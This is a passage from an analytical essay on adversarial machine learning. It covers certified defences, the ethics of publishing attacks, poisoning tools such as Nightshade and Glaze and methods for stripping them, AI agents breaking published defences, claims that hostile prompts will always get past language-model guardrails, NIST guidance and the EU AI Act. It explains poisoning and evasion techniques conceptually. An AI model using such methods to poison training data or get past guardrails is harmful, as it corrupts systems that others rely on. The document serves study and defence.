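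In return, the defender always has the model's parameters, which the attacker often lacks. Goodfellow called it a myth that attackers need this access, since adversarial examples transfer between models. That is right in principle, but transfer is unreliable, as the road tests on commercial cars showed. Attackers can also query the target. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), note that recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. If a developer publishes the parameters, the defender loses this advantage in access.

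The shared computation is also a weak reason to restrict attack code. Every standard tool for training networks can compute the input gradient, and FGSM takes a few more lines of code, so a ban on attack libraries would inconvenience students and defenders more than a competent attacker.

### Why defence looked harder in 2017

People often argue that defending is harder than attacking because an attacker needs only one success, whereas a defender has to stop every attempt. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) gives two more careful reasons. The first is that finding an adversarial example means solving a complex optimisation problem, and mathematicians have few tools for describing the solutions to such problems, so it is very hard to show that a defence rules them all out. The second is that a defended model has to give good answers on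 every possible input, although models normally receive only a tiny share of them.

Even when researchers limit how much an attacker may change an input, the number of possible inputs is enormous. If an attacker may move each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph by up to 8 steps in either direction, each value has 17 options. A single photograph then has about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions, and a test can try only a negligible fraction of them.

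Goodfellow and Papernot also complained that defences were not adaptive. Each one closed some vulnerabilities and left others open, and an attacker who knew the defence could switch methods. They left open whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in machine learning. In cryptography, defenders seem to have it, given reasonable assumptions. In physical conflict, attackers do, because building a nuclear bomb is much easier than building a city that can survive one.

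The no free lunch theorem in its usual form does not settle the question against the defender. It holds that, averaged over all possible datasets, no learning algorithm does better on new points than any other. But the theorem assumes nothing about the structure of the problem, while research on adversarial examples assumes that small changes to an input do not change the correct label.

They suggested looking to differential privacy, which protects individuals' data with a guarantee that holds whatever the adversary knows or can do. Image classifiers now have similar guarantees.

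### Certified defences

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated distance of a particular input can alter the model's answer. It covers every attack within that distance, including those nobody has invented yet. Goodfellow and Papernot said this kind of guarantee was missing.

The most widely applicable method is randomized smoothing. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues derived it from differential privacy, and Jeremy Cohen and colleagues improved it in 2019. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network and returns the most common label. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets that label, and p is more than half, then the answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

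radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. It is 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%, which gives certified radii of 0.32 and 0.58 when σ = 0.25.

The proof considers the worst way the network could label the noisy copies. Suppose the network labels 99% of them "truck". When an attacker moves the image, the noisy copies move with it. The attacker gains most if a flat boundary separates the "truck" copies from the rest and the image moves straight towards it. That boundary is 2.33 standard deviations away, so "truck" keeps its majority until the image has moved 2.33σ.

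The same expression appeared in the argument that adversarial examples follow from mistakes under noise, where it was an upper bound on the distance to an ordinary network's nearest mistake. For a smoothed classifier, it is a lower bound on the distance at which the answer can change. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the certificate depends on the network only through p, so the method works with any classifier.

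Engineers can't classify every possible noisy copy, so they estimate p from a sample, and the certificate holds with a stated confidence. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that engineers usually sample tens or hundreds of thousands of copies per input. A larger sample can certify a larger radius. If every sampled copy gets the same label, 100 copies support a radius of only 1.5σ at 99.9% confidence, while 100,000 copies support 3.8σ. At one millisecond per copy, the larger sample takes 100 seconds, which is too slow for a car approaching a stop sign.

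### Certificates without sampling

Another approach limits how fast the network's score can change. If moving the input by a distance r changes the score by at most K·r, K is called a Lipschitz bound. For a classifier with two classes that decides by the sign of its score f(x), the certified radius is

radius = |f(x)| / K

A score of 0.7 and a bound of 1 give a radius of 0.7. With more classes, the engineer compares the winning class with each of the others and takes the smallest radius.

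Finding a small K is difficult. Multiplying the bounds of the separate layers gives a valid bound for the network, but it is often too large to be useful. If each of 20 layers can stretch distances by a factor of 1.5, the product is about 3,300 and the radius in the example shrinks to 0.0002. The network may be far less sensitive than this bound suggests, since one change is unlikely to be stretched by the maximum factor at every layer.

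In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this by building the network mostly from operations that preserve distance exactly. Their weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it. Ordinary gradient steps would spoil this property, so the training procedure turns each step into a small rotation. They also replace convolution, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels. They prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves every distance only if it just shifts the image, with or without reversing its sign. Their network therefore shifts some of its features by one position, horizontally or vertically, and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix them.

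Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. *LipNeXt* reaches one to two billion parameters and certifies images without random sampling. On ImageNet, it improved certified robust accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at a radius of 1. Certified robust accuracy is the share of images that a model both classifies correctly and certifies.

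A third method is formal verification, in which software checks mathematically whether any permitted input changes the model's answer. Vassilev and colleagues describe it as promising but computationally demanding, hard to scale to large networks and restricted in the operations it can handle.

### What a certificate leaves out

A Euclidean radius of 1 is small for a photograph. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, and an attacker who changes them all equally can move each by only 0.66 of a step on the 0-to-255 scale within that radius. A sticker that turns 100 black pixels white has a Euclidean size of about 17, which puts the altered image far outside the certified region. Cropping the picture does the same.

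A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. If a model already mistakes a truck in fog for a ship, the certified answer may be "ship". Bugs in the verification software can make the proof itself wrong. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established neural network verifiers.

Certificates can even help attackers. In *Et Tu Certifications* (2024), Andrew Cullen and colleagues used them to find better adversarial examples. A certificate guarantees that no adversarial example exists within a given radius of the input, so an attacker can skip that region when searching. Publishing the certificate with each answer is therefore itself a dual-use decision.

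*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) concludes that the approach is far from ready for wide use in securing real systems. That seems fair, but certificates do refute the claim that defenders can never get ahead of attackers, because no attack can succeed within the certified distance. Diffusion purification, which uses a diffusion model to clean an image before classifying it, offers no certificate. Kassis and colleagues broke it, as Talluri reports, by computing its gradients correctly and sampling its random choices properly. Other researchers combined a diffusion model with randomized smoothing, which does provide a certificate, so better attack methods will not help within the certified radius.

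### Is a complete defence impossible?

Some researchers argue that no complete defence can exist for language models. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. He concludes that some hostile prompts will get past any set of guardrails. In June 2026, his employer, NIST (2026), presented such a proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

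The advice is good, but the theorem does not seem to establish the conclusion. Vassilev shows that certain statements about the length of the shortest program that outputs a given prompt are unprovable, but a filter can block a prompt without any information about that length. A filter that blocked every prompt would stop every hostile one, though it would be useless. A convincing impossibility theorem would therefore need a condition about letting legitimate prompts through, which this theorem lacks.

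Vassilev's practical point does not depend on the theorem. An attacker learns nothing from the proof about how to construct a successful prompt, and each update to the guardrails can disable prompts that worked before. This favours defenders who search for new attacks themselves and respond quickly.

### Does publication help attackers more?

Papernot and colleagues gave two reasons for releasing CleverHans. Developers need attacks for adversarial training, and researchers need a common standard for measuring robustness. If every team writes its own attack, a high score may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was badly written. The CleverHans team agreed to treat any bug fix that changed a benchmark result as a major new version, so that nobody would compare scores from before and after the fix.

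The CleverHans paper claimed too much when it said that a high score obtained with the library would correspond to a robust model. Its own example of a well-reported result is an accuracy of 97.9% under FGSM, which a network can achieve through gradient masking alone. A shared tool removes one source of error, but researchers can still choose a weak attack from it. Published attacks later showed that many such results were misleading, including several of Goodfellow's own. If those attacks had been kept private, engineers might have gone on trusting the defences.

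The harms of publication are harder to measure. The evidence so far suggests that attackers do not rely on published research, whose methods we would otherwise expect to find in real incidents. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing websites. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, none of which came from an optimisation-based attack. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images. ID.me, an identity verification service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of others, and one man later got past the checks with wigs.

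However, analysts in the phishing study saw only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A well-computed adversarial example would have made the detector confidently wrong, so the page would never have reached them. The study therefore shows that simple tricks are common, but it does not rule out sophisticated ones.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, offers a better framing, in which the effect of publishing depends on whether attackers would have found the method anyway and whether defenders can use it. Disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders because the vendor can issue a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same of AI research.

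Whether publishing an attack reduces misuse depends on how quickly engineers can repair the model. As a rough example, suppose one criminal group would discover an attack on its own and use it unnoticed for 24 months. If researchers publish the attack, ten groups will use it until the model is repaired. Publication then reduces the total months of misuse only if the repair takes less than 2.4 months. After more than a decade, nobody has found a complete repair for adversarial examples.

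That counts against publication less than it might seem to, because a repair is not the only possible response. An operator who knows that a model is fragile can immediately add a second check, keep a person involved or decline to use the model for that purpose. These measures help little if the vulnerable product is already on the road, which is a good reason to tell the manufacturer first, as the researchers who tested commercial cars did.

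Language models may be changing the balance by doing work that used to require an expert. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked AI agents to break published defences. The best agent broke 75% of defences in simplified, exercise-like form, but 13% when it had to work with the researchers' real code. Another model broke 54% and 21%, respectively. AI agents have improved a lot since, so these figures are probably now too low. If an agent can turn a written description into a working attack, withholding the attack code protects less than it used to. Defenders can also use the agent to test a model before release.

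Publication seems to have helped defenders of image classifiers more than attackers, mainly because it stopped people from relying on defences that did not work. The case for publication is weaker when the work is a ready-made attack on a particular product that its owner cannot quickly change.

### Disruption as self-protection

So far, the attacker has been someone like a fraudster, and the defender has had a legitimate service to protect. In several well-known projects from the University of Chicago, however, the attacker is a person who never agreed to supply data to the model.

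All three tools described here solve much the same problem. They take a person's image x and look for a small change δ that makes a network's internal description of the image, F, resemble that of something else:

min over δ within a visibility limit of [ distance between F(x + δ) and F(target) ]

This is a gradient search on the input, like PGD. But the altered images are meant to enter somebody's training data, so the tools poison training rather than fool a model that is already trained.

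*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) protects users from face recognition by altering their photographs so that the features a recogniser extracts resemble those of a different person. If a company collects the altered photographs from the web and trains a face recogniser on them, the recogniser associates the user's name with the wrong features and fails to match an ordinary photograph of the user taken later. Shan and colleagues reported protection rates above 95%, and complete success against three commercial services.

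*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) protects an artist's style by altering each picture so that, to a network, it resembles the same picture redrawn in another style. A charcoal portrait might look like an abstract painting to the network while people still see charcoal. An image generator trained on the altered pictures to imitate the artist learns the wrong style.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) goes further by altering a picture of, for example, a dog so that its features resemble those of a cat, while keeping the caption "dog". A generator trained on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs. Fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, because even a huge training set contains relatively few pictures of any one thing.

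Glaze and Nightshade raise different moral questions because Glaze spoils the result only for someone who copies the artist, while Nightshade can also affect customers who have never heard of the artist and only want a picture of a dog. Nightshade's designers present it as a way to make unlicensed training more expensive, to give companies a reason to pay for pictures. Vassilev and colleagues observe that poisoning tools made for artists may become harmful if malicious people use them. Nightshade could also corrupt a model whose developer had permission to use every image.

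### Removing the protection

These tools have a structural weakness, which Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues explained in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). Users alter a photograph once and publish it, and it then has to fool every recogniser trained on it, including those that use techniques invented later. A company can keep the photographs and wait for better techniques. It can also run the protection tool on its own pictures of known people and train a recogniser on the results with the correct names. This form of adversarial training defeated the protection.

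Artists face the same problem. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools. They processed protected pictures with simple methods, such as adding noise and then enlarging them with an off-the-shelf upscaling model, and trained an image generator on the results. People then compared the generator's output with imitations based on unprotected pictures. Hönig and colleagues concluded that an imitator can easily bypass all the protections they tested.

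*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) learns to recognise the protection. Anyone can download the artists' tools and apply them to ordinary pictures to make as many matched pairs of protected and unprotected images as they want. A network trained on such pairs estimates the pattern a tool has added, and LightShed subtracts it. LightShed detected pictures protected by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy. It also worked to some extent against tools it had not seen in training.

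In these cases, attack is harder than defence. People who use Fawkes or Glaze are technically attackers, but they publish their altered images first and cannot change them afterwards, while the company can study them for years. Trained networks beat websites' distorted CAPTCHAs for a similar reason.

Hönig's paper shows imitators how to remove the protection, and artists cannot recall pictures that are already online. But the methods are so simple that imitators would probably have found them anyway. Here too, the main benefit of publishing an attack is that people stop relying on a protection that doesn't work. An artist who trusts a broken tool may publish work that would otherwise have stayed offline.

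### Robust models in the wrong hands

In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kendra Albert, Jonathon Penney, Bruce Schneier and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar make the corresponding point about defences, which they argue can help to suppress dissent. A government that uses face recognition to identify protesters benefits from adversarial training just as a bank does, because a more robust model is harder for protesters to evade with make-up or patterned glasses.

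The argument also covers other attacks, such as membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Security researchers usually treat it as a breach of privacy, but a patient or an artist could use it to find out whether a company trained on their data without permission. In that case, a defence against it would protect the company from scrutiny.

This does not mean that engineers should leave models fragile. A weakness that helps a protester can also help someone pass as another person at a border, and protesters can't count on it, as the history of Fawkes shows. Albert and colleagues instead look to efforts to control the commercial spyware industry, which aim to hold companies responsible for whom they sell to and how customers use the product. This seems more promising than hoping a model's weakness will protect the right people.

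The premise that disruption is harmful therefore depends on who runs the model, what they use it for and who else relies on it. The perturbation itself doesn't reveal any of this. Two people could wear the same patterned glasses, one to commit fraud and the other to attend a demonstration.

### NIST's guidance

In NIST's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning, which is voluntary guidance, Vassilev and colleagues treat attack research as part of defence. They recommend that anyone proposing a new defence also try to break it, because a defence has to withstand attacks its designers did not foresee. They list adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as three defences against evasion attacks that have proved resilient, but note that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data and takes more computing time.

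They recommend no particular balance between accuracy and robustness. In most cases none is mathematically best, so an organisation has to choose one that suits its own use. The only clear mistake is to pick a model when another is better on one measure and no worse on the other. They also warn that adversarial testing alone may not be enough for high-stakes uses, although it can make an attack take more effort than many attackers will spend.

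NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its 2025 report, SP 2400-102, on November 9, 2026, and is accepting comments until December 18. The draft focuses on attacks against agentic systems, which take actions as well as produce answers, and on how to mitigate those attacks. It uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 report used "AI". Five of the six earlier authors wrote the new draft, which builds on the previous series.

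### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The article separates problems that this literature often groups together as "robustness". One paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which would include many unusual but innocent inputs. Another covers deliberate attacks and requires measures, where appropriate, against threats including training-data poisoning and adversarial examples.

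The Act describes adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which is almost word for word the broad definition that Goodfellow and his OpenAI co-authors published in 2017. The Act's definition sets no perturbation budget, so a provider that reported only a good score at 8/255 would address a small part of what the article covers.

Article 15 requires measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, but it does not prescribe adversarial training or any other method. This leaves much of the detail to technical standards. Talluri credits Panfili and colleagues, who identified legal difficulties in writing those standards, with the first systematic comparison between the article and the vocabulary of machine learning research.

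An amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It postponed the providers' duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and some kinds of biometric identification, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

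Albert and colleagues' concern also applies to this law. Where the Act permits the police to use remote face recognition, it classifies the system as high-risk, so the provider will have to take appropriate measures against adversarial examples. Article 15 makes no exception for inputs from people who alter their appearance to avoid being identified.
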